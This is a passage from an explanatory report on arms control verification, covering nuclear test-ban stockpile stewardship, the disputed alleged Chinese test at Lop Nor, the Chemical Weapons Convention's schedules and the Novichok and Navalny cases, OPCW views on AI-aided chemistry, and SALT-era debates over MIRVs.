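The treaty restricts testing only of a warhead's nuclear part, which leaves out most of the approximately 6,000 components that the National Academy of Sciences counted in a typical modern American weapon. Engineers can test the batteries, fuzes and electronics as often as they like, and can drop a complete bomb with inert material in place of the plutonium.

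The nuclear part has to be checked less directly. Garwin describes technicians taking eleven warheads of each type out of the stockpile every year, X-raying them, taking them apart and testing the pieces. If they find corrosion or a crack, scientists simulate the warhead with the flaw included to judge whether it matters. A perfect warhead is symmetrical, so a program can calculate a slice and infer the rest. A crack breaks the symmetry, and Garwin estimated that the full calculation needed at least 1,000 times more computing power. In 1999 a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory took 20 days to run the first three-dimensional simulation of the explosion of a warhead's first stage, and the result explained a test failure more than 20 years old.

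Scientists check these programs against the archive of more than 1,000 American tests and against new laboratory work, including subcritical experiments, laser shots and X-ray images of mock warheads with inert material inside. The weapons laboratories also review one another's conclusions. Every year since 1996 the laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command have written letters on whether the stockpile needs a nuclear test, and as of 2012 they had concluded that it did not.

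The laboratories express their confidence in a warhead as a ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, which the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains. For each important measure of performance, M is the gap between the expected value and the minimum the warhead needs, and U is how far wrong those two figures might be. The warhead should work if M/U is well above one, but confidence is poor if it is close to one or lower. Engineers can raise the ratio by increasing the margin, and much of the simulation and laboratory work is meant to raise it by reducing the uncertainty.

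The National Academy of Sciences committee pointed out that the United States had hardly ever exploded a warhead to see if it worked. The country had carried out far too few tests to measure reliability statistically, and had never identified a need for a programme of regular tests on old warheads. In the last decade of testing, it exploded about one stockpile weapon a year, almost always a newly made one, to check production. Most other tests were for developing new designs, so designers lost much more from the end of testing than the people maintaining the stockpile did.

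### Old warheads, adapted warheads and new ones

Garwin concluded in 1997 that the established nuclear powers could keep their existing weapons safe and reliable for at least several decades without tests. The National Academy of Sciences committee agreed in 2002, provided the programme had enough money, skilled people and manufacturing capacity. In 2012 the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, found that the technical capabilities for this were better than the committee had anticipated. One reason was a finding that the plutonium cores of warheads should last at least 85 to 100 years.

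These three judgements are not fully independent, because Garwin served on both committees. But the 2012 committee had ten more years of experience to draw on, and it reported failures. Surveillance funding had fallen from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009. The production complex had struggled to make a material called Fogbank after a gap in production, and requalifying the process took until 2008. Nuclear tests would not have fixed these problems, which were about budgets and lost manufacturing knowledge.

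The studies disagreed more about adapting proven designs. Garwin accepted that a state could design and build new weapons within the range of its experience, but said it would not have full confidence in them. He thought the nuclear powers would mostly stick to maintaining existing types, and warned against changing materials and then relying on computation to show that the change was harmless. The 2002 committee was more open to putting a tested nuclear component into a modified or new delivery system. For deploying more weapons of a tested design, it thought the main obstacle was limited capacity to make plutonium cores rather than the lack of tests.

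In the same year, some American weapons specialists went further. They expected that improved simulation, checked against the test archive, would let designers adapt proven warheads to new military missions and put them into service without a nuclear test. But they thought any new weapon would have to stay close to designs that had already worked and avoid ambitious savings in size or material.

By 2012 official opinion had moved in their direction. In 2002 the committee had treated changes to the nuclear part of a warhead as risky and best avoided, but in 2012 the National Research Council reported that the government was seriously considering them, mostly to improve safety and security. The council distinguished three approaches. Refurbishment replaces parts with nearly identical ones, reuse takes parts from another tested warhead, and replacement uses new parts that follow tested designs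 but may differ in some respects. The council considered reuse and limited design changes technically feasible, though some would need case-by-case analysis and better science than existed at the time.

None of the studies concluded that simulation could replace tests for a radically new weapon. Garwin's example was an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, an idea from the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. The 2002 committee accepted that under the treaty the United States could not certify new designs with the confidence it had in its existing ones. A simulation program that is reliable for designs similar to those in the archive can still be wrong about one that works differently, and only a test would reveal the error.

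### What a thousand tests are worth

Simulation is useful only if there are past tests to compare it with. Older American computer programs contained adjustable values that scientists tuned until the calculation matched the test, to make up for gaps in their understanding of the physics. Newer programs rely less on tuning, but scientists still have to check the results against past explosions. Failed tests are especially useful because a program that predicts a known failure is more convincing than one that predicts only successes.

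A country new to nuclear weapons can buy a computer to simulate explosions. By 2001 an ordinary desktop machine was about as powerful as the supercomputers of the late 1980s. The country can also learn a lot from published physics, but without an archive of test results it has no good way to find out which of its calculations are wrong. The United States has more than 1,000 test results to check against, while North Korea has six declared tests.

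Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. This suggests that simulation is not yet a complete substitute for testing, because if it were, those countries would have little catching up to do.

Garwin also cautioned against assuming that newcomers must repeat history. A country building a telephone network today does not start with vacuum tubes, and a country building nuclear weapons would benefit from fifty years of progress in physics, computing and engineering. He thought a state could secretly build a crude first-generation weapon without a test and have reasonable confidence in it. The state would have less confidence in more advanced untested designs, and very little in an untested thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful type that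 the established nuclear powers rely on.

### Did simulation defeat the ban?

Critics could argue that the test ban became pointless once the leading nuclear power no longer needed tests, but that depends on what the ban was for.

If the aim was to stop nuclear explosions, simulation helped. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO. The treaty doesn't account for all of the decline, since the last Soviet test was in October 1990 and the last American one in 1992, both before negotiators had finished the text. The National Academy of Sciences committee also noted that ending American tests was easier because the military had no requirement for new designs that needed testing. Even so, simulation made it easier to maintain weapons without testing. When the US Senate declined to approve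 ratification in 1999, an important factor was doubt that the United States could do this. Stewardship addressed that doubt, so a less capable programme would probably have put the moratorium under more pressure.

The ban has a mixed record of slowing new designs. It still appears to block radically new warheads, or at least any that a cautious government would rely on. But it is a weaker barrier to modified warheads than it was in 1996, and the studies of 2002 and 2012 suggest that it weakens as simulation improves. It never restricted missiles, guidance or the other delivery technology that greatly increased the danger under SALT I. It is also hard to say how much of the restraint has had technical causes. The United States considered a nuclear earth penetrator and a Reliable Replacement Warhead in the 2000s and built neither. The National Research Council attributed the failure of such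 projects variously to technical or political objections, missing policy guidance and lack of money.

Stewardship also preserved the ability to break out of the treaty. Garwin wrote that a large part of the programme was meant to maintain the ability to design, test and manufacture new weapons if the treaty collapsed. A state can honour a test ban for decades while remaining ready to leave it, and the monitoring network would not detect the preparation.

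Simulation has done the least damage to the third purpose, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. The ban was never a complete barrier, since a state can build a crude weapon without testing. Garwin wrote in 1997 that Israel and Pakistan had not conducted an explosive test, though others believed they had weapons or components ready to assemble. Pakistan tested the following year. The ban does make it hard for a newcomer to trust anything more advanced, and simulation without test data does not remove that difficulty. North Korea, which had not signed the treaty, overcame it by testing openly, and the monitors detected every test it declared. In 1997 Garwin thought the constraints on proliferation were already more legal and political than technical, although he considered controls on nuclear material extremely important.

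### The dispute over very small tests

The current problem with the ban is that some explosions may be too small to detect. In 2019 the US government alleged that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small supercritical tests. An advisory group of the CTBTO (2019) replied that all signatories understood the treaty to require zero yield, but this could not settle whether anyone had broken it.

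In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had instructed his administration to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues think he was probably referring to the small tests that Russia and China are alleged to have carried out. Both countries deny the allegation. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, has said Moscow would respond if another power tested.

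In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, made the accusation specific: he said China had carried out a test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. He called it a "yield-producing" explosion and said China had used decoupling to hide it, as NDTV reported. The CTBTO answered on 6 February that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

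On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, and that the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

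The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the CTBTO said it could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone. This is compatible with its first statement, though that had sounded more like a denial. The coordinates it published for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, but locations for such weak signals are presumably rough.

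Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the proportions of the different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But he said the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event remained possible. He did not see strong conclusive evidence either way. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examined that day's records by comparing waveforms, a technique that can pick out weak signals. He started from three possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened.

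The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the accusation, though the American officials may have unpublished intelligence. In October, Daryl Kimball still described the charges against China and Russia as lacking independent confirmation in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). How much an undetected test would matter also depends on its size. Garwin considered tiny nuclear yields useless for new designs, but he was referring to experiments with yields of a few kilograms. The CTBTO said the reports about China concerned possible yields in the hundreds of tonnes, so his reassurance does not obviously apply.

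The United States is trying to improve its detection of underground nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons programme, set off a large chemical explosion under the Nevada desert (NNSA, 2026). It used a cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a muffled nuclear test and collect data for better sensors, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The newspaper said Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

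Better sensors could lower the detection threshold, but distinguishing a subcritical experiment from a slightly supercritical one would still require access to the site. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites. His association and others proposed this in 2005, when some governments called it premature.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues have proposed one such check. Inspectors would place a radiation detector 20 centimetres from the sealed vessel, between a month and a year after an experiment, and measure the gamma rays from the debris. The researchers generated 66 million simulated measurements and trained a machine learning model to estimate the nuclear yield from them. The model correctly classified tests as above or below a limit of one kilogram of TNT more than 95 percent of the time, even for yields within 100 grams of the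 limit. They have tested it only on simulated data, and measurements from a real vessel may differ.

Their method also doesn't directly measure what the rule prohibits. The working rule depends on whether α rose above zero, but the gamma rays only show the yield. Inspectors could find that an experiment had released the energy of 50 grams of TNT and still be unsure whether it was legal. The researchers suggest that a limit on yield might be easier to verify. That would bring back the kind of rule the superpowers adopted in 1974, with a limit more than a hundred million times lower.

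## The list of controlled items: chemical schedules and Novichok agents

SALT I and the test bans limited specific things, launchers and explosions. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not be so specific, because industry routinely makes and uses poisonous chemicals. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but attackers in Syria have used it as a weapon. The Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, therefore bans chemicals according to their intended use. It also lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

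### A broad ban and three lists

Diplomats call the broad ban the general purpose criterion. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes", as quoted in a policy brief by FDD (2026), an American think tank. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, a laboratory could justify a small amount of nerve agent for testing gas masks, but not a tonne.

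A rule of this kind does not go out of date when chemists invent a new chemical. In *Updating the CWC*, Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) call it a pillar of the treaty's resilience because it prohibits purposes rather than technologies.

Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the Convention also has an annex with three lists, or schedules, of toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. The schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and how closely inspectors watch them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives the number of industry inspections in 2025 for each category.

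| Category | What it covers | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, such as sarin and VX | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Possible weapons or precursors with peaceful uses in smaller quantities | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Possible weapons or precursors that industry uses widely | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Large plants making organic chemicals that are on no schedule | 130 |

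Nearly two-thirds of the inspections took place at plants in the last category, so routine inspection does cover some production of unlisted chemicals. However, these plants are large industrial sites, and inspecting them would not reveal a laboratory making a few grams of a new poison.

Schedule 1 imposes the strictest duties. A state has to tell the OPCW about any facility that makes these chemicals, accept inspections there and declare each year's planned work in advance. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, told Chemistry World that the OPCW monitors the permitted stocks down to milligram quantities. But Costanzi and Koblentz note that a laboratory does not have to declare its Schedule 1 chemicals if it makes less than 100 grams of them a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. That threshold is sensible for preventing a chemical war, but an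 assassin needs far less than 100 grams of a nerve agent.

### Banned long before 2019

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a loose name for several families of nerve agents. Former Soviet scientists say a research institute at Shikhany developed them from the 1970s. One of the scientists, Vil Mirzayanov, later published what he said were the agents' structures. Russia has consistently denied researching or producing them. The Convention's drafters left Novichok agents off Schedule 1, although Western governments knew of the programme by the 1990s.

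The Convention has prohibited using any of these agents as a weapon, or making or keeping them for that purpose, since the day it took effect. People often say, wrongly, that the agents were legal until 2019, when the Convention's members voted to list them. Press coverage encouraged the mistake. Chemistry World corrected a headline suggesting that the members had just banned the chemicals, though the article itself explained that the 2018 attack in Salisbury was already a breach. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) makes the same point, but its title implies the opposite.

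Adding a Novichok agent to Schedule 1 did, however, require states to report making it. Before the listing, a state could make the agent for defensive research, in whatever quantity that research justified, without telling the OPCW. If inspectors had somehow found the material, they would have had to argue about what it was for. After the listing, failure to report production above the small exempt quantities was a violation whatever the purpose. Showing that a state left something out of a declaration is much easier than proving what it intended.

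The omission was also less complete than most accounts suggest. Schedule 2 already contained a broad description of certain precursors. Kelle, who worked on policy at the OPCW until the end of 2019, found in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that this description covered some of the chemicals called Novichoks. The agent used in Salisbury, however, was not on any schedule.

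### From Salisbury to the amendment

On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok agent. Both survived. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and she died on 8 July. Britain blamed Russia and charged two Russian intelligence officers. It also told the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council that Russia had failed for years to declare a chemical weapons programme dating from the 1970s. Russia called the accusations unfounded.

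An OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW called it only a toxic chemical and avoided the word Novichok, which does not appear in the amended schedules either.

Several governments quickly saw that the list was out of date. In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead to an amendment, and Russia suggested that the Director-General draft one. But only a member state can propose an amendment. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Some accounts date the proposal to 25 October, when the OPCW circulated the text.

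Russia submitted its own package of five additions on 30 November. The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019; Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the Council rejected the Russian package, mainly because OPCW staff had found that one of the five additions did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

The Council's recommendation would have become final if no member had objected within 90 days. Russia objected on 9 April, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package, so both proposals went to the annual conference of all members. Russia tried to merge them, but the three sponsors refused. Russia dropped the disputed item in September. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. This was the first change to the schedules since the Convention took effect. The OPCW's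 *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the joint proposal, describes the Salisbury agent as "a toxic chemical that is unscheduled".

The amendment took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Kelle gives the date as 20 June, but Costanzi and Koblentz give 7 June, as does Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020).

Kelle could not say how many states then had something new to declare. Some apparently did, because the OPCW added several of the chemicals to its handbook for declarations and its database of reference measurements. Laboratories use the database to recognise a substance in a sample, so listing a chemical is useful even when nobody declares anything. Listing came too late to expose the original Soviet work. States do not have to declare a Schedule 1 facility they have already dismantled. Russia announced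 in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany, and Costanzi and Koblentz point out that this would spare Russia from declaring the institute.

### One entry, billions of chemicals

Chemists can often alter a small part of a poisonous molecule without making it harmless, so a list of individual chemicals is easy to get around. The joint proposal instead described two families of chemicals. Each description works like a template, with some parts of the molecule fixed and others free to vary within stated limits.

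Kelle worked out how many chemicals such a template could cover. Each family has four variable positions. Two of them can each take 880 forms, and the other two can together take 386,760, which gives

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion

possible chemicals. This is a minimum, since Kelle left out some permitted variations that would remove any upper limit. Almost all of these chemicals exist only on paper.

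Russia complained that the families were too broad, because some of their members might not be very toxic, and that two families might not be enough. Its own package named just seven chemicals from the same two families. States would have known exactly which substances to declare, but a weapons designer could have evaded the list by slightly altering a listed chemical. The package also contained two families of carbamates, one further Novichok agent, and a group of 14 chemicals that some books had associated with the Novichok name. Russia later dropped the 14 chemicals.

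The carbamates have no connection to the Salisbury poisoning and are not chemically related to Novichok agents, though they inhibit the same enzyme in the nervous system. The United States studied them as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized them. Russia presumably proposed them to draw attention to that research, but they do belong on the list. Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the addition and recommended a survey of other carbamates, some reportedly as potent as the nerve agent VX.

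Schedule 1 therefore gained four entries: two for the broad Novichok families, one for the single extra Novichok agent and one for the carbamates. In April 2020, before the amendment took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that it still did not cover the single agent's close relatives or another Novichok family that Mirzayanov had described.

Broad families are also harder to use. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the template, but many of the officials who apply the Convention are not chemists and want a list of names. Kelle describes proposals for software that would do the check for them, although states would first have to agree on how to test and approve it.

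### The Navalny samples of 2020

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia to Moscow. Doctors in Omsk treated him before he was flown to the Charité hospital in Berlin. Germany asked the OPCW for technical help on 4 September, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020). An OPCW team took its own blood and urine samples and sent them to independent laboratories.

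The laboratories found a nerve agent resembling chemicals in two of the new entries. The OPCW (2020) announced that this compound "is not listed in the Annex on Chemicals". Some reports describe the case simply as another Novichok attack, omitting that the newly amended list did not cover the agent. Maire, a French member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, counted five separate tests that found a substance related to the listed agents, so the finding does not rest on the OPCW's samples alone.

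Kelle reports that the compound combined features of the second broad family and the single-agent entry. This fits the warning Costanzi and Koblentz had given four months earlier, but outsiders cannot confirm the match because the OPCW's public summary does not identify the compound. A template that covers hundreds of billions of chemicals can still miss one that differs in a part the template holds fixed.

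Members could extend the list again, and Costanzi and Koblentz have argued that they should. Kelle agreed that the schedules are useful but concluded that no list will ever be complete, and a later case supports that conclusion.

### A frog toxin outside every family

Navalny returned to Russia and died in prison on 16 February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) concluded that poisoning was very likely the cause of death. Epibatidine comes from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia.

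Extending the Novichok entries would not have helped, because epibatidine is chemically unrelated to those agents. It is on none of the schedules, although the OPCW's Director-General says it is more toxic than VX, which is on Schedule 1. Chemists began making it in the 1990s in search of new painkillers, but gave up because the gap between an effective dose and a dangerous one was too small. Anyone searching the medical literature for failed drugs could find other substances that are too poisonous to prescribe, and a schedule could hardly list them all.

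Russia rejected the accusation and disputed the OPCW's authority to discuss it. Its representative argued that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Lenta.ru's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального* (2026) reports that he said toxins fall under the separate treaty on biological weapons.

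The argument that the Convention excludes toxins is weak. In his reply to the five governments on 2 March, the Director-General wrote that the Convention covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory. He also told the Executive Council that Schedule 1 lists ricin and saxitoxin, two poisons from living things, so the drafters clearly did not mean to exclude toxins. Both treaties can apply to the same poison. His reply settled the legal category but did not establish who had given Navalny the toxin, and he referred to epibatidine as "reportedly" identified.

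In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, Germany's deputy representative told the Council on 11 March that the case revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme alongside Novichok, and formally asked for answers under the Convention's clarification procedure (Korczynski, 2026). A single poisoning is fairly weak evidence of a whole programme, since a killer needs only a tiny amount of poison.

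On 3 July 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians, including four employees of a scientific centre called Signal. Radio Svoboda's *В ЄС оголосили санкції проти шести росіян* reports that, according to the EU, the four had studied how to make epibatidine and published articles about it, and this work had helped develop the toxin as a weapon. Britain also sanctioned two Russian research staff over the toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*.

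The Signal research shows how hard the general purpose criterion is to apply before an attack. Chemists elsewhere had published work on making epibatidine for medicine, which was legal. The same work becomes a violation if its purpose is to kill someone, but a reader cannot tell that purpose from an article in a chemistry journal. Because epibatidine was unlisted, nobody had to declare the work or let an inspector ask about it.

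### What the ban does without a list

The broad ban has worked fairly well after attacks. The OPCW could help Britain and Germany even though both agents were unlisted, and its findings gave governments a firm legal basis for condemning the attacks. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats after Salisbury, and the European Union imposed sanctions on the suspected attackers. If the Convention had banned only listed chemicals, Russia could have argued that an unlisted one was outside the OPCW's mandate, as it tried to do with epibatidine.

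The ban also covers chemicals that no state would want to put on Schedule 1. Police in many countries keep CS, a common tear gas. The Convention allows police to use it but bans it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has made three technical visits to Ukraine and has several times confirmed CS in samples from the battlefield. In a separate statement on 10 March, Korczynski said Ukraine had registered more than 12,500 cases of Russian forces using riot control agents or chloropicrin, a choking agent. That figure is Ukraine's own, and the Director-General says both sides are making more allegations. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so listing did not prevent its alleged use.

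A broad ban does not by itself provide for attribution, an official finding of who carried out an attack. In June 2018 the members told the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In January 2026 OPCW investigators published their fifth report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of Syrian air force units had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. The staff have no such standing authority for any other country. The Director-General told the Council that the members decide case by case whether to set up a similar investigation elsewhere. In the Salisbury and Navalny cases the OPCW identified the chemical, and national governments accused Russia.

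The Convention gives members ways to demand an explanation. On 5 October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia about the first Navalny poisoning. Russia replied two days later with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions. It also accused four Western governments of misusing the Convention. A group of 55 states repeated the request that November. They could have requested a challenge inspection, in which one member demands that inspectors visit a suspected site in another. Kelle thought they had decided against this for the time being, and doubted that an inspection would produce more than circumstantial evidence.

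The broad ban cannot provide regular declarations and inspections before anything happens. A state must declare any chemical weapons it owns, listed or not, but one with a secret programme will leave them out.

That last problem also limits the value of listing. Syria concealed much of its programme even though it relied largely on chemicals, such as sarin, that were on the schedules from the start. OPCW staff have raised 26 issues with Syria's declarations since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. They think more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme. Listing a chemical makes honest states more transparent and concealment easier to prove, but someone still has to find hidden laboratories.

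### Computer-aided discovery

The schedules were easier to maintain when inventing a new class of poison took a large state laboratory many years. Chemists now use machine learning to predict a molecule's properties, including its toxicity, and to plan how to make it. In December 2024 the OPCW's Director-General asked a temporary group under the Scientific Advisory Board to examine how artificial intelligence could affect the Convention.

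The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that AI tools are already changing the relevant parts of chemistry. They could help the OPCW anticipate threats that the schedules do not explicitly cover, but they could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical or modify an existing one. The report covers only current and near-term developments, which makes its warning more credible, but its executive summary does not estimate how much easier that work has become.

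After designing a molecule on a computer, somebody also has to make it and test whether it is as toxic as predicted. Costanzi and Koblentz noted in 2020 that recent computer studies disagreed with the very high toxicity Mirzayanov had reported for Novichok agents, but they did not say which was wrong. Prediction has presumably improved since then, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that every molecule a program marks as deadly would be a usable weapon.

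For this reason, the group's findings on laboratories may matter more than its findings on design. Some laboratories now run experiments automatically or do work for customers who send instructions online. Most are still advanced research facilities, but the equipment is becoming cheaper and easier to buy. The group expects that such laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill and change the traditional signs of weapons work. An inspector who looks for specialised staff and a dedicated building could miss a programme that has neither.

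Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) summarise the group's 16 recommendations in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The group recommended that the OPCW itself use these tools to explore possible new threats and assess the risks from unscheduled precursors. It also recommended that the OPCW keep an inventory of companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis, prioritising those that do not verify their customers, and identify early signs of misuse, such as suspicious patterns of queries.

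The first of these could help members extend the schedules before an attack, which they failed to do with Novichok agents. But the OPCW would also hold a catalogue of untested poisons, and publishing an entry would point potential attackers to that chemical. The other two would have the OPCW monitor the software and its users, whereas the schedules cover chemicals. The Convention does not require software companies to declare anything, so for now the OPCW would depend on their cooperation.

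## Whether the gaps were surprises or choices

A common explanation for gaps like these is that weapons technology changed faster than verification did. It assumes that negotiators did not foresee the change, could not have monitored it, and would have covered it if they could. If all three assumptions are true, the remedy is better forecasting and sensors. If negotiators foresaw the gap and chose to leave it open, those remedies would not have helped much. The evidence is best for MIRVs, because the United States has declassified much of its internal debate about them.

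### American forecasts of a MIRV race

American officials predicted the MIRV race years before the United States signed SALT I. Kieninger found in the declassified files that Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, warned President Johnson about it in January 1968. McNamara said that accurate MIRVs on the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, could destroy American Minuteman missiles in their silos. In 1969 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that each SS-9 could carry eight warheads by 1978, so 400 missiles could deliver 3,200 warheads. That June, 45 members of Congress warned that the nuclear genie would be out of the bottle once the United States had finished testing MIRVs and begun deploying missile defences on a large scale.

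Spiers, the head of the State Department's politico-military bureau, gave a more detailed forecast in a secret memo of 13 March 1970, a month before the first full round of negotiations. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970) estimated that without limits the Soviet Union could have up to 3,600 reentry vehicles by the middle of the decade and up to 4,600 by its end, and that 3,300 of the 4,600 could destroy hardened targets such as silos. The United States planned to have more than 7,000 by 1976. Spiers expected the United States to lead at first and the Soviet Union to benefit later, because its large missile could lift seven times the payload of a Minuteman.

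The American figure was close to the number of missile warheads that Norris and colleagues later counted. By their count, the Soviet build-up started more slowly than Spiers had allowed for but ended 1980 about 50 percent above his upper estimate. He had still correctly predicted the build-up and the reason for it.

Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, made the same point to Nixon's National Security Council in the summer of 1969. If an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, he said, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He added that the negotiators might fool themselves into thinking they had accomplished something.

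In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. But according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), he had sent Nixon a memo on 13 July 1970 explaining that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* lists what may be the same memo. An aide thought the forecast in the listed memo was negative enough to make a reader wonder why the United States would want a SALT agreement at all, and Nixon called it "a very thoughtful paper".

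Kieninger is less critical of Kissinger and Nixon, arguing that they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop MIRVs. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the Interim Agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He was right about the agreement's five years, but three years after they ended, the lead in missile warheads had almost gone. By March 1973, before Soviet MIRV tests had begun, he was telling a colleague that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem", so at most the speed of their development surprised him.

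### Whether the United States could check a ban

American intelligence agencies concluded in July 1968 that they could detect MIRV flight tests but could not tell which deployed missiles carried MIRVs. Spiers took the same view in 1970. He thought a ban on deployment alone would need highly intrusive random inspections of warheads on missiles, which the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse, so he proposed relying on a ban on flight tests.

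Spiers wanted that ban to cover every kind of multiple reentry vehicle, including those that could not be aimed separately, because a state could use tests of the simpler kind to develop MIRVs. It would also cover manoeuvring warheads and some devices for getting past missile defences. Each side would announce its permitted tests beforehand and hold them at agreed ranges, which would make the tests easier to monitor.

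The Defense Department disagreed. The Soviet Union had already tested the SS-9 with three warheads, and some officials argued that these might be MIRVs or something close to them. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, telling Congress in 1969 that the Soviet Union might deploy the triple warhead after more ground tests but no more flight tests. If so, a flight-test ban would have come too late. The three warheads turned out not to be independently targetable, but Foster could not have been sure of that in 1969. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, told Congress in 1972 that there was no sense in discussing whether the warheads could be aimed independently.

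The Pentagon had a better argument about missile defences. Both countries were developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming warheads, and MIRVs were a way to overwhelm them. Laird agreed in June 1969 that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but by September he opposed one because he thought the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough. The Soviet Union had a large network of anti-aircraft missiles, and American officials feared that it could secretly upgrade them to intercept warheads. Spiers took this risk seriously, so he thought a MIRV ban might make sense only if both sides kept their missile defences very small.

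Two groups of outside government advisers agreed that American intelligence could safely monitor bans on MIRVs and on missile defences without on-site inspection. One was the General Advisory Committee, a panel chaired by the lawyer and former official John McCloy, which wrote to Nixon in May 1970. The other consisted of Kissinger's own scientific advisers, including Richard Garwin.

So a ban could be monitored, but only for a short time. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of the Minuteman and planned 21 more over the next year, for a total of 28. Harold Brown later said a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests. A ban in mid-1969 would have stopped both countries before either had a reliable weapon. In April Senator Edward Brooke had urged Nixon to propose to Moscow a moratorium on MIRV tests, but Kissinger advised against it because it would limit the president's options. By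 the summer of 1970 the American tests were complete, and satellites could not verify any ban that would still have treated both countries equally. Satellites had real limits, but those limits became an obstacle after Nixon's government chose to keep testing.

### The offers of April 1970

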